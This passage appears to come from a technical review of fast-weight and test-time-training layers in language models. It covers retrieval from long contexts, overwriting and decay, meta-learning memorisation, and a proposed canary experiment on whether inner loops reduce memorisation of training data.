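where v is the target, v̂ is what the layer read, g is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and N(i) is the number of times the chunk used the slot. Dividing by N(i) averages competing writes. A second inner loss changes the keys so that the tokens in a chunk spread over more slots.

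Adding three such layers takes a model from 112 million to 519 million parameters, but only about 116 million are active for any token. Training is still almost three times slower, partly because the software for sparse updates is less refined.

For the needle test, Zhao and Jones hid five six-digit numbers in each text and asked for one of them. After one reading, models with these memory layers often found the requested number less than 10 per cent of the time. A second reading raised this to over 50 per cent in many cases, and further readings raised it to over 70 per cent. The models had trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens but could retrieve numbers from texts of 128,000 tokens.

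The update rule suggests that rereading helps because one write may close only part of the gap between v̂ and v. With eight equally weighted slots, a fully open gate and no other token using those slots, the first write closes an eighth of the gap. The second closes an eighth of what remains, and four writes close about 41 per cent in total.

This is strong evidence of context memorisation, because the experimenters could also inspect the slots. In one example, most of the slots that the model read while producing the digits 964876 contained the correct next digit, taken from the right place in the text. The comparison with full attention is weaker, because their full-attention models had also trained on 4,000 tokens and degraded quickly on longer texts. The full-attention model of Tandon and colleagues, which had trained at 128,000 tokens, scored 99 per cent at that length.

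Interference affects even this memory. Over 32,000 tokens, a model that spread its accesses evenly would use each slot exactly once. On passages from novels, the model used only 32 per cent of the slots, and 83 per cent of its accesses went to slots it used more than once.

Zhao and Jones then tested how long stored information lasts. They adapted the fast weights to six kinds of text in turn, without a reset: mathematics problems, court opinions, philosophy papers, medical papers, technical chat and patents. Each stage used four million tokens, and after each one they measured the loss on new text of all six kinds. Loss fell on the kind of text the model had just adapted to, but the improvement often vanished after later stages.

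That isn't surprising given the amount of writing. Each stage has four million tokens, and each token accesses eight slots, which makes 32 million accesses, or about 122 per slot. Each write moves a slot towards its latest target, and the rule doesn't protect what the slot stored from an earlier domain.

### Ways to limit overwriting

Gradient steps at test time can overwrite both the general knowledge that the adaptable layers started with and the details they picked up earlier in the same text. Tandon and colleagues add an MLP to each adaptable block and keep it fixed during the inner loop, but this addresses only the loss of general knowledge. They don't report results without the extra MLP, so its benefit is unknown. It also can't prevent all damage, since Luo and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter model became worse at predicting real text after learning from 128,000 tokens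 of its own output.

A decay gate works on earlier details, but by removing them. Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets it out, first shrinks the whole matrix and then corrects the value stored under the current key:

W(t) = α(t) W(t−1) + β(t) [v(t) − α(t) W(t−1) k(t)] k(t)ᵀ

The slow weights choose α and β for each token. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of shrinkage by adding a penalty of (λ/2)|W|² to the inner loss, which makes each gradient step multiply the old weights by 1 − ηλ. Small differences in decay compound over a long text. With α at 0.999, about 37 per cent of an entry remains after 1,000 tokens and 0.03 per cent after 8,000, whereas at 0.9999 about 45 per cent remains after 8,000.

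*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) compared three designs on RULER's single-needle tests. In repeated filler, DeltaNet, which has no decay, found the needle almost perfectly at every length, while Mamba 2, which decays but doesn't correct errors, got much worse beyond 2,000 tokens. In real essays, which contain far more to store, DeltaNet fell behind at longer lengths because it couldn't erase irrelevant content. Gated DeltaNet, which both decays and corrects errors, did better on the essays and beat Mamba 2 on long identifiers.

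Decay therefore helps when a memory is filling up with clutter and hurts otherwise. Decay also fades the engineer's name in the bridge report as fast as the boilerplate around it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes finer controls, including a separate decay rate for each channel and separate gates for erasing and writing. In the table above, Gated DeltaNet's gates show no benefit over window attention alone at 128,000 tokens.

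Rescaling the weights after each write, as LaCT does to keep them stable, can also erode what they already store. If a row starts as (1, 0) and three writes each add (0, 1), rescaling to length 1 after each write reduces the original entry to 0.71, then 0.38, then 0.20. Raghavan and colleagues found that five steps with rescaling broke down when the memory had many pairs to store, so they removed the rescaling.

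Elastic Test-Time Training pulls the fast weights back towards a reference point after each write. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, introduced it in April, adapting a method for learning tasks one after another. For each weight, with θ′ its value after the write and θ* its anchor, the correction is

θ(new) = θ′ − λF (θ′ − θ*)

After a write, the method moves each fast weight back toward its anchor by a fraction λF of the distance between them. The anchor is a running average of the weight's past values, so it moves slowly as the model reads. F is an estimate of the weight's importance, based on how much recent chunks changed it. Suppose a write moves two weights from 1 to 1.8 and both anchors are at 1. If λF is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second, they end up at 1.4 and 1.76.

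Ma and colleagues tested this on images rather than text. A model received 32 pictures from a video of a moving scene, in four chunks, and drew the scene from other viewpoints and times. The pull raised its score from 26.9 dB to about 29.9, halving the squared error. With a fixed anchor, the score was 28.3. Moving the anchor to the latest fast weights at every chunk gave only 27.0, because the pull then only shortened the current step.

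The error on training scenes rose as the test scores improved, so part of the benefit probably comes from less overfitting. The scores average over the whole scene and don't separate the first chunk's content from the last's, so they don't show directly that the pull preserved older content.

### Resetting between documents

A reset is the most complete protection for the starting weights. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) restores the fast weights before each independent context, so damage from one document can't affect the model's work on later ones. A reset doesn't protect details within a document, though, because updates from page 30 can still overwrite what the weights stored from page 3.

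Resetting the fast weights also erases any information the model could have used on the next text. Zhao and Jones split long documents into segments of 4,000 tokens and carried the fast weights from one segment to the next. Freezing the fast weights raised perplexity considerably on these long documents but much less on short educational texts. The gain from updating them probably came partly from information in earlier segments, which a reset at every boundary would have erased.

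When to reset fast weights therefore depends on how long earlier input stays useful. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SReWAM*, gave a robot controller fast weights that persist from one camera image to the next and reset when a task ends. This memory raised the success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 77.1 to 78.9 per cent, and further tests found that carrying it across images helped. Tandon and colleagues also cite a robot that adapted to its own video stream and improved much more when it never reset.

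### Beside attention or in its place

Some models with fast weights retrieve well from long texts. One is MemDLM, which Pei and colleagues tested with the whole text in the prompt, so its attention could look up every token. TTT-E2E has only its fast weights to retrieve a needle outside its attention window, so its failure is consistent with MemDLM's success.

*EASE-TTT* (2026) makes this division of labour explicit. It keeps the full text in attention, picks out passages that seem relevant to the question, and takes gradient steps on adapters that change the attention queries, to shift attention towards those passages. This gave better answers than reading the full text without updates. The adapters don't need to contain the answer, because attention can still retrieve it from the text. *Select-TTT* (2026) treats test-time adaptation and more efficient ways of processing long texts as separate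 improvements that a model can combine.

A model may also gain little from storing details in fast weights when its attention can reach the whole context. When Zhao and Jones added their memory to models with full attention, the gates settled near zero, so the memory mostly went unused. Limiting attention to 512 tokens during 90 per cent of training made the models use it more.

Fast weights can still replace part of what attention stores if they are updated in a way that suits retrieval. Titans and the slot memory of Zhao and Jones both retrieved facts from far outside any attention window, and E²-TTT, from *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, did so at 16,000 tokens. All three train their fast weights to associate keys with values, whereas TTT-E2E trains them only to predict the next token. But this difference in objective can't fully explain the results, because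 the key-value binding model that Tandon and colleagues trained found the passkey only 1 per cent of the time at 128,000 tokens.

The model with full attention in one layer of six shows that keeping exact entries doesn't guarantee retrieval either. A sliding window can also keep the wrong entries, since it always drops the oldest. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) treats the stored keys and values themselves as fast weights and learns which entry each new pair should replace. With a store of fixed size, the model retrieved needles at context lengths where dropping the oldest entry failed.

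## Can the base model memorise its training tasks and ignore the fast weights?

If the slow weights can solve the training tasks alone, the model can learn to ignore the fast weights, even when those have plenty of room for the context. In *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, Yin and colleagues trained a MAML network to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes, given one example of each. Although the inner loop ran on every training task, the slow weights memorised the answers, and the network got 99.2 per cent right on those tasks before taking any inner steps. On new characters, it got 7.8 per cent right after adapting, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

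### Fifty objects and their standard poses

The object-pose experiment shows how this happens. Yin and colleagues made greyscale pictures of 65 objects, such as aeroplanes and sofas, turned to random angles on a table. Each object is one task. The network receives 15 pictures of the object with their angles, and must then predict the angle in other pictures of it. The angles are measured from the object's own standard pose, which the network never receives directly, so it needs the examples to infer that pose for a new object. But training uses only 50 objects, so a network can learn to recognise each one, store its standard pose in the slow weights, and ignore the examples.

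Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent, so complete memorisation means that

I(ŷ\*; D | x\*, θ) = 0

where ŷ\* is the network's prediction, D the task's examples, x\* the test picture and θ the slow weights. Memorisation does no harm if the right answer, y\*, doesn't depend on the examples either. It hurts when I(y\*; D | x\*), the information that the examples hold about the right answer, is much larger than what the network takes from them.

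Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. Standard image tests ensure this by shuffling the labels between tasks, so a dog may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next, and the network has to use the examples. The pose tasks don't conflict, because each picture has only one correct angle. Shuffling isn't always an option. If a system adapts to each patient's medical history, for instance, pairing symptoms with random prescriptions would destroy the relationship it has to learn.

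Yin and colleagues tested MAML on several sets of tasks without such conflicts. In the sine-wave test, an extra input told the network which of 20 heights the wave had. At test time this input was random, so only the example points were of any use. For the character and image tests, every class kept the same label throughout training. The last column shows the results with a penalty on stored information:

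| Test | MAML | MAML with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves (squared error) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Object pose (squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Omniglot characters, 20 classes, one example each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot characters, 20 classes, five examples each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, one example each | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The pose scale runs from 0 to 10 for a full turn, so the typical error fell from about 84 degrees to 54. The problem also occurs without gradient steps. A conditional neural process, which summarises the examples with a network instead of taking inner steps, had a pose error of 8.48, close to the 8.3 or so that always answering 5 would give if the angles are evenly spread.

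In the pose test, networks that memorised had lower training error than networks that used the examples, so choosing the run with the lowest training error would select one that memorised.

### Limiting what the slow weights can store

The penalty makes it expensive for the slow weights to hold precise values. Each penalised weight becomes a random draw from a bell curve with a learned mean μ and spread σ. The outer loss then includes a cost for every curve that differs from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1:

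½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero for a weight with mean 0 and spread 1, which is pure noise, and about 2.3 for a weight with mean 1 and spread 0.1. Storing the standard poses of 50 objects takes more information than storing a general procedure for reading a pose from examples, so the penalty is lower for the procedure. In the sine-wave network, the penalty pushed the weights attached to the extra input close to zero.

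The penalty applies only to weights that the inner loop doesn't adapt, which matters more than the penalty's exact form. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, reduced the neural process's pose error only from 8.48 to 6.86. Putting noise and an information penalty on all the weights gave an error of 7.73, while putting the penalty on the picture-processing weights alone gave 2.89. A penalty on every weight also restricts the part of the network that learns from the examples, so it doesn't favour using them over memorising.

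Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information in the network's internal signals, but this worked less reliably. They suspect the network could sometimes work out the angle from memory and pass on only the answer, which takes few bits.

### Making the training tasks conflict

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, changed the tasks instead. They added a random shift to the angles, the same for a task's examples and its test pictures. The same picture of a sofa then has several right answers over the course of training, and the network needs the examples to determine which one applies. They prove that such an invertible change increases the uncertainty about the answer, given the picture, by exactly the entropy of the shift. With four equally likely shifts, the network has to get at least 2 bits from the examples.

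Other results in the same paper weaken the comparison between 5.39 and 2.26. MAML's 5.39 came from a version with weight decay, and removing the decay reduced the error to 3.74, which closed about half of the gap. Adding random shifts then reduced it to 2.34. Rajendran and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing the 2.26, even with the published code and advice from its authors.

A MiniImagenet experiment separated the effect of conflict between tasks from the effect of variety among them. MAML's accuracy was 30.2 per cent with fixed groups of five classes and fixed labels. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised it to 42.7 per cent, and drawing new groups each time raised it to 46.0 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from shuffling the labels, which made the tasks conflict.

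When the training tasks don't conflict, the model can memorise them but doesn't always do so. On Omniglot with five classes, MAML reached 98.1 per cent with fixed labels and 98.7 per cent with shuffled ones when the experimenters stopped training at the best validation score. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that enough training data can prevent memorisation. The random seed can also affect the result. Of two MiniImagenet runs that differed only in their seed, one answered the training tasks well before adapting, while the other used the examples, but in a way that worked only on the training tasks.

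### Little adaptation without memorisation

A network may adapt very little even though it has not memorised its tasks. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, trained MAML on MiniImagenet with shuffled labels, then let the inner loop change only the final layer at test time. Accuracy fell only from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five. The lower layers produced almost the same features before and after adapting.

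They then removed the final layer too. The network compared the features of a new image with those of the examples and gave the most similar examples the most weight. It scored 48.0 per cent with one example and 62.2 per cent with five, with no gradient steps at test time. It still needed the examples to link images to labels. The slow weights had learned features that suited every task, rather than the answers to particular tasks.

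The inner loop did matter during training. When Raghu and colleagues tested features from several kinds of training in this way, MAML's features scored 48.4 per cent and an ordinary classifier's scored 39.7. Features from training on all the tasks together, with no inner loop, scored 26.5, below the 32.9 of an untrained network. Such joint training is nearly hopeless when labels are shuffled, so the ordinary classifier is the fairer comparison. As with MemDLM and FocuSFT, most of the benefit remained when the inner loop no longer ran.

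These results come from test images similar to the training images. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL, a variant whose inner loop adapts the lower layers and keeps the final layer fixed, beats MAML when the test images come from a different dataset. Reusing features may therefore be a poor strategy when new tasks are less like the training tasks.

### When text makes the context necessary

Language-model training has no labelled tasks, but each document can serve as a task. A model can predict a later token from the earlier ones, or from what its slow weights have stored about this document or similar ones. Most experiments on which source a model uses rely on attention to carry the context, so their results apply to fast weights only by analogy.

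Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by one to identify. By default, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either store the labels or copy them from the sequence. The model copied more when the character to identify also appeared earlier in the sequence, when there were more classes and each was rarer, and when a character's label varied between sequences. Each of the first two changes also made the model rely less on stored labels.

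In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare. When Chan and colleagues gave their classes a similar distribution, one model stored the labels of the ten most common classes and copied labels for new classes, but it never stored the labels of the rare ones. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to copy. Chan and colleagues didn't test networks with fast weights, which may not share this failure.

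Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, used data closer to ordinary text. They trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies of 50,000 invented people. When each document stated a person's details once, the model stored the details but couldn't use a biography in its prompt to answer questions about someone new. When documents stated the details twice in different words, the model still stored them and also learned to use the prompt.

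That second result does not fit the offloading argument well. The model could have copied a detail's second mention from the first, but nothing earlier in the document helped it predict the first, so training still rewarded storing the detail. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) proposes that a model stores less when its training context already contains the relevant information, because using the context also lowers the loss. This could be true of second mentions even while first mentions still cause the model to store details in its slow weights.

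A small amount of error in the context can also make a model rely on it less. Kim and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the details in the opening paragraphs with wrong ones. As training went on, the model came to rely on its stored knowledge over the prompt, and it got worse at using the prompt for people it had never seen. Accuracy on those people ended at 31.5 per cent when everyone in the training data appeared equally often. It ended at 84.0 per cent when the data had a few very common people and many rare ones, probably because the rare people kept the model practised at using the context. Fast weights usually keep a less exact record than attention, which might make a model more likely to stop using them for the same reason.

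A model can depend on its context without learning from it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label a character after seeing two labelled characters, one of them from the same class. Early in training, the network copied the label of the matching character. Later, it used its slow weights to link the character to a label, and used the context only to find that label among the two given. When the experimenters swapped the two labels, the early network's answer changed but the late network's did not.

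The late network takes the link between character and label from its slow weights, but it has not completely memorised the task, because it fails if the right label is missing from the context. A model reading the bridge report could similarly use the worked examples to see which grades occur and take their meaning from the letterhead. Singh and colleagues found that copying lasted when the context contained the same image that the network had to identify. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar competition over pairs of tokens, in which using the context is the only approach that works for rare pairs.

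Earlier tokens are therefore most necessary for predicting details that are rare or new, recur within a document, and vary between documents in ways that nothing else reveals. The engineer's name on page 40 is one such detail, but the county's grading convention isn't, because it can be inferred from the letterhead. Such details make up only a small part of ordinary text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) copied sentences to later points in the same training sequence to train models in recall. Even with a sentence repetition rate of 10 per cent, only 2.86 per cent of tokens counted as tests of recall.

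### Repeating documents over many epochs

Repeating a detail within a document encourages a model to use the context, but repeating the whole document during training discourages this. On the first pass through the bridge report, the slow weights can't supply the engineer's name. By the tenth, the opening lines may be enough for the slow weights to supply the name on page 3 as well as page 40. The same opening always leads to the same text, so repeated documents are like pose tasks with a fixed set of objects. Chan and colleagues found that, with enough repetition, even models that began by copying often moved towards stored labels. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that memorisation also increased with repetition in checkpoints of OLMo-2 13B, an open language model.

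Repetition may also damage the circuits that use the context. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that repeating a small fraction of the data at certain frequencies disproportionately damaged induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the overall harm when a tenth of the training tokens came from repeated documents. For a model with 344 million parameters, about a hundred repeats did the most harm, wasting about a third of the training compute. Repeating more documents fewer times, or fewer documents more times, did less harm. They also cite a finding that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times does almost no harm. All these results are based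 on the loss on new text, so they don't show how much the models still used their context.

### Why an inner loop is not enough

An inner loop gives a model another way to predict a detail, but doesn't stop the slow weights from storing it. The outer loss depends only on the final prediction, so either route can lower it. In the Omniglot experiment, after the inner loop, the network that memorised and the network that adapted both got nearly all their training answers right. Large models can store more, which may be one reason Fast Weight Layers helped them less.

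The remedies from image tasks would need changes for text. A language model's unadapted weights hold its grammar and general knowledge, so a strong information penalty on them could do a lot of damage. It is easier to make the training examples conflict. Each time training returned to the bridge report, software could give the engineer a new name and use it throughout the document. With 1,000 equally likely names, a correct prediction on page 40 would need about 10 bits from the context, and the slow weights could not learn a single right answer. This would suit arbitrary details such as names and reference numbers, but changing real facts this way would teach the model falsehoods.

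### Measuring the loss before and after adaptation

The clearest sign that the MAML network had memorised its tasks was its 99.2 per cent accuracy before adaptation. With the penalty, accuracy before adaptation was 5.0 per cent, the same as guessing, although accuracy after adaptation was again close to 100 per cent. The equivalent test for a language model is to reset the fast weights and measure the loss on a passage, then let the inner loop train on the text before that passage and measure the loss again. The inner loop must not train on the passage itself, because that would automatically lower the second loss.

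An experimenter would do this for documents from the training set and for new documents of the same kind. These invented losses show what the results might look like:

| What training produced | Training documents, before and after | New documents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Little stored, adaptation works | 3.0, 2.5 | 3.0, 2.5 |
| Training documents stored, adaptation works | 2.0, 1.9 | 3.0, 2.5 |
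| Training documents stored, adaptation unused | 2.0, 1.9 | 3.0, 2.9 |

An experimenter who tests only on training documents and finds a small improvement can't tell which of the last two rows applies. A small improvement on new documents doesn't prove memorisation either, since the features may already suit those documents, as in Raghu and colleagues' experiments. Attention may also have already supplied the details, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a short attention window.

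A test for stored conventions, as opposed to stored text, needs new reports both from counties in the training data and from a county outside it. If the slow weights store the grading conventions of thirty training counties, the model will have a low loss on the grades in a new report from one of those counties before any adaptation, but not on the grades in a report from a thirty-first county. The model has learned to use the worked examples only if adapting to them lowers its loss on the thirty-first county's grades.

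## Does the inner loop reduce memorisation of the training data?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have measured whether the inner loop reduces memorisation of the training data. The benchmark scores that Pei and colleagues report for MemDLM and FocuSFT don't show whether it does, because a model could be equally good at finding facts in a new text whether it reproduces all of its training responses or none of them.

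The gap already existed in 2021, when the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* asked whether tests that detect training data would behave differently on a task's training examples, which the inner loop uses, and its validation examples, which the outer loop uses. For now, the best evidence comes from related designs whose effect on memorisation researchers have measured.

### How to measure what a model has stored

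The most direct test is extraction, which checks whether a model continues a training passage word for word from its opening. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the training data repeats the passage more often, and when the prompt is longer. Extraction rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of each factor, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. A fair comparison of models with and without the inner loop therefore needs models of the same size and prompts of the same length.

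A test of memorisation also needs passages that the models have never seen, for comparison. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 sequences from the pretraining data of a one-billion-parameter model, and the model could still complete a significant number of them word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* reports that when the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

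A canary is a made-up secret that an experimenter plants in the training data, such as a random four-digit code in a customer's record. General ability can't supply the code, so any knowledge of it must come from training. Even if the model doesn't produce the code, it may rank it above other codes. Exposure measures this:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

With 10,000 possible codes, exposure is 13.3 if the true code ranks first. A code the model has never seen typically ranks around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1.

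A membership test checks only whether a passage was in the training data, usually by whether the model's loss on it falls below a cutoff. It can detect traces of training data that extraction misses. In one case in *How much do language models memorize?*, a membership test scored 0.97 out of 1 even though the experimenters could extract nothing. But for models trained on as much text as current ones, the paper predicts that such tests will do no better than chance on an average passage.

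Capacity estimates count stored bits. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048 contains 704 bits, or 11 per token. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, then 100 bits are enough to encode it, and the model has stored the other 604. *How much do language models memorize?* adds up these stored bits across sequences and estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. An inner loop doesn't add slow weights, so it probably doesn't change this limit much, but it could change how much of the capacity is used for training text.

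None of these measures tests how much useful knowledge a model has. A model that can no longer recite the bridge report's liability notice should still be able to define a pier. An inner loop that removed facts shared by thousands of documents would make the model less useful, so an experimenter should test factual knowledge separately from verbatim recall.

### When the context contains the secret

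The strongest indirect support for offloading comes from a canary study at OpenAI. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to produce responses that contained a secret code. The code was also visible in the input in one condition, so the model could copy it, and hidden from the input in the other. The loss included the code in the response in both conditions, and the researchers tested the finished models with the code hidden from the input.

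When GPT-OSS-20B trained with the code hidden, its median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 repeats. With the code visible, it was still below 1.2 after 64 repeats, close to the value for an unseen code. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which read the codes from screenshots, reached its maximum exposure after 4 repeats with the code hidden. With the code visible, its exposure was only 1.39 after 128 repeats. When the experimenters put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B copied the new code 100 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B copied it 91 per cent of the time.

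The offloading argument predicts this, because copying from the context removes almost all of the error. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* proves that a longer context can reduce the minimum amount of task information that the weights need for a given accuracy. The proof covers only this minimum, and gradient descent may store more.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried an intermediate condition in which the input contained the full code in a disguised form, such as binary, that the model had to decode. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, exposure was between the levels in the other two conditions for up to 16 repeats, and close to the maximum with more repeats. Partial help from the context therefore slowed memorisation but did not prevent it.

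Fast weights may be more like this intermediate case, because a few gradient steps usually remove only part of the error. Attention can also copy any visible code immediately, whereas fast weights have to learn each code from scratch.

### Neurons that hold repeated text

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) set aside some of a model's neurons to absorb text that the training data repeats. In their small experiments, 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP layer were active for every document. The other 30 per cent were sinks. A fixed subset of these was active for each document, chosen by its identification number, so the same sinks were active each time training returned to that document. After training, the researchers removed all the sinks.

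The training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the sinks removed, loss on those stories was about 66 per cent of its value in a model that hadn't memorised them, so the shared neurons still held some of the text. Loss on new stories was about as low as in the ordinary model. In larger tests, with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between loss on repeated stories and loss on new ones.

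Ghosal and colleagues explain this by how much the sinks and the shared neurons forget between repetitions of a story. Training on other documents partly erases what the shared neurons have learned about the story, and in an ordinary model the next repetition restores it. The sinks are active less often, so they forget less. When the story returns, they already predict much of it, so the shared neurons receive little gradient for relearning it. Late in training, the loss on repeated stories, measured without the sinks, began to rise, which suggests that the shared neurons were losing text they had stored earlier.

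The sinks relied on each story keeping the same identification number. They still worked when the number was wrong on up to 10 per cent of visits, but at 50 per cent they isolated the stories much less well. Fast weights may have a similar problem, because they start every visit with no record of the last one. The comparison isn't exact, since a story with a wrong number trains sinks that belong to other stories, while fast weights take several training steps on the story before the slow weights change.

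An earlier attempt by Ghosal and colleagues shows another risk. They updated one group of neurons only on repeated stories and the rest only on all other stories. The model learned more slowly, and removing the first group made it worse at predicting new stories, because the other neurons had come to depend on that group. Slow weights could come to depend on fast weights in the same way, although MemDLM and FocuSFT show little sign of it.

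Loss is a fairly weak test of privacy, because a determined attacker might still recover text that a model no longer predicts well. Ghosal and colleagues leave tests of such attacks to future work.

### Facts kept in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, moved facts out of the weights and into a database. They used a language model to find facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text, stored 54.6 million of them, each as an entity, a relation and a value, and inserted database lookups into the text. During training, the model learned to write the query, but the loss excluded the returned value. The model could then use that value in the text that followed.

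The database stays the same between visits to a document and remains available after training. To measure what the weights had stored, the experimenters switched it off. These are scores for a model with 382 million parameters, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy of facts in generated biographies | Completing factual statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Trained with the database, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
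| Trained with the database, database on | 31.9 | 58.1 |

Without the database, the model completed fewer statements than the ordinary model, so its weights seem to hold fewer facts. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model had learned to look facts up and no longer could. But a separate fine-tuning test on invented authors supports the explanation that the weights hold fewer facts. The loss on the facts fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high in the model trained to look them up.

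The score of 38.5 per cent is far from zero. Some answers are easy to guess, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. They tested recall of facts rather than word-for-word recall, so a model of this kind might still reproduce the sentences around a missing value.

This method protects the slow weights from memorisation more directly than an inner loop does, because it excludes the retrieved values from the loss, so the slow weights aren't trained to predict them.

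### What a reset changes

A sink or a database still holds a detail when training returns to the document, but fast weights have to relearn it within a few steps. Each time, they leave some error for the slow weights to correct, and these small corrections can add up over many visits to the document.

Suppose the fast weights or the sink remove 90 per cent of the error on a detail at every visit, and the slow weights then correct 10 per cent of what is left. If the slow weights forget nothing between visits, they end up holding this much of the detail (the figures are arithmetic, with no experiment behind them):

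| What else absorbs the detail | After 1 visit | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Fast weights that reset | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| A sink that keeps its content | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The inner loop reduces memorisation a lot for a document that appears once or ten times, but much less for one that appears a hundred times. To match the sink, it would have to remove nearly all the error at each visit. If it left a thousandth of the error, the slow weights would hold 1 per cent of the detail after 100 visits. But stronger inner loops produced worse models in both MemDLM and FocuSFT, so reducing memorisation this way might also make the model worse.

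Fast weights would reduce memorisation more if the slow weights forgot some of the detail between repeats. If the slow weights lose 5 per cent of what they hold between repeats, they level off at about 66 per cent of the detail with ordinary training and about 16 per cent with the resetting fast weights, because the smaller corrections can no longer keep up with the losses. How much an inner loop reduces memorisation may therefore depend on both the number of repeats and the spacing between them.

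### An experiment that could settle the question

An experimenter could plant made-up records in the training data, each with its own random four-digit code. Some records would appear once, some 10 times and some 100 times. The experiment would compare four kinds of training:

1. Ordinary training.
2. Training with an inner loop on the same tokens that the outer loss scores, as in MemDLM.
3. Training with an inner loop on earlier tokens only, as in TTT-E2E.
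4. Ordinary training with as much compute as the inner-loop runs, at several learning rates, compared at the point where its loss on new documents matches theirs.

If no run of the fourth kind can match both the compute and the loss, the experimenter needs a separate control for each. The control for loss matters because a model that has learned less overall will also have memorised less.

After training, the experimenter would reset the fast weights and measure each code's exposure. If the fast weights have a learned starting value, as in the models of Cai and colleagues, the experimenter should reset them to that value, because it may hold training text. Exposure has a maximum, which GPT-OSS-20B reached by 16 repeats. At 100 repeats, two models could therefore have the same exposure even if one gave the code a much higher probability, so the experimenter should record the probabilities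 too.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found several other factors that could distort the comparison. With GPT-OSS-20B, canary codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the codes did so, but 13.3 when others appeared more often. Moving codes that appeared eight times from the first fifth of training to the last raised their exposure from 3.7 to 13.3 at a constant learning rate, but lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3 when the learning rate fell over time. All the runs therefore need the same records in the same order and the same learning-rate schedule. The experimenter should also test each number of repeats both in a separate run and in a mixture.

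The main outcomes would mean the following:

| Exposure after the reset | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lower with the same-token inner loop than in ordinary training and the matched control | The inner loop reduces memorisation |
| Lower than in ordinary training, but no lower than in the matched control | Extra compute or slower learning explains the reduction |
| Lower after 1 and 10 repeats, but not after 100 | The inner loop only delays memorisation |
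| Lower with the same-token inner loop, unchanged with the earlier-token one | The fast weights must train on the secret itself |
| The same in every run | The inner loop doesn't protect the secrets |
| Higher with an inner loop | The fast weights absorb mainly what documents share, leaving more of the secrets to the slow weights |

The fourth outcome is likely if each record contains its code only once, because an inner loop that trains on earlier tokens can help only with details that recur. Some records should therefore contain the code twice, too far apart for attention to connect the two mentions.

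The experimenter should also repeat some natural passages. When Ghosal and colleagues tried to remove memorised text from ordinary models, they found random strings easier to remove than stories, apparently because models store stories in the same neurons they use for language in general. An inner loop might likewise reduce memorisation of random codes more than memorisation of prose.

A low exposure after the reset still wouldn't prove the code was gone. The outer loop trains the slow weights to adapt quickly, so a few gradient steps on the rest of a record might bring its code back. The experimenter should take these steps on every model, including the ordinary ones, and measure exposure again. If the code returns more readily in the models trained with an inner loop, their slow weights have kept it in a form that the first test misses.

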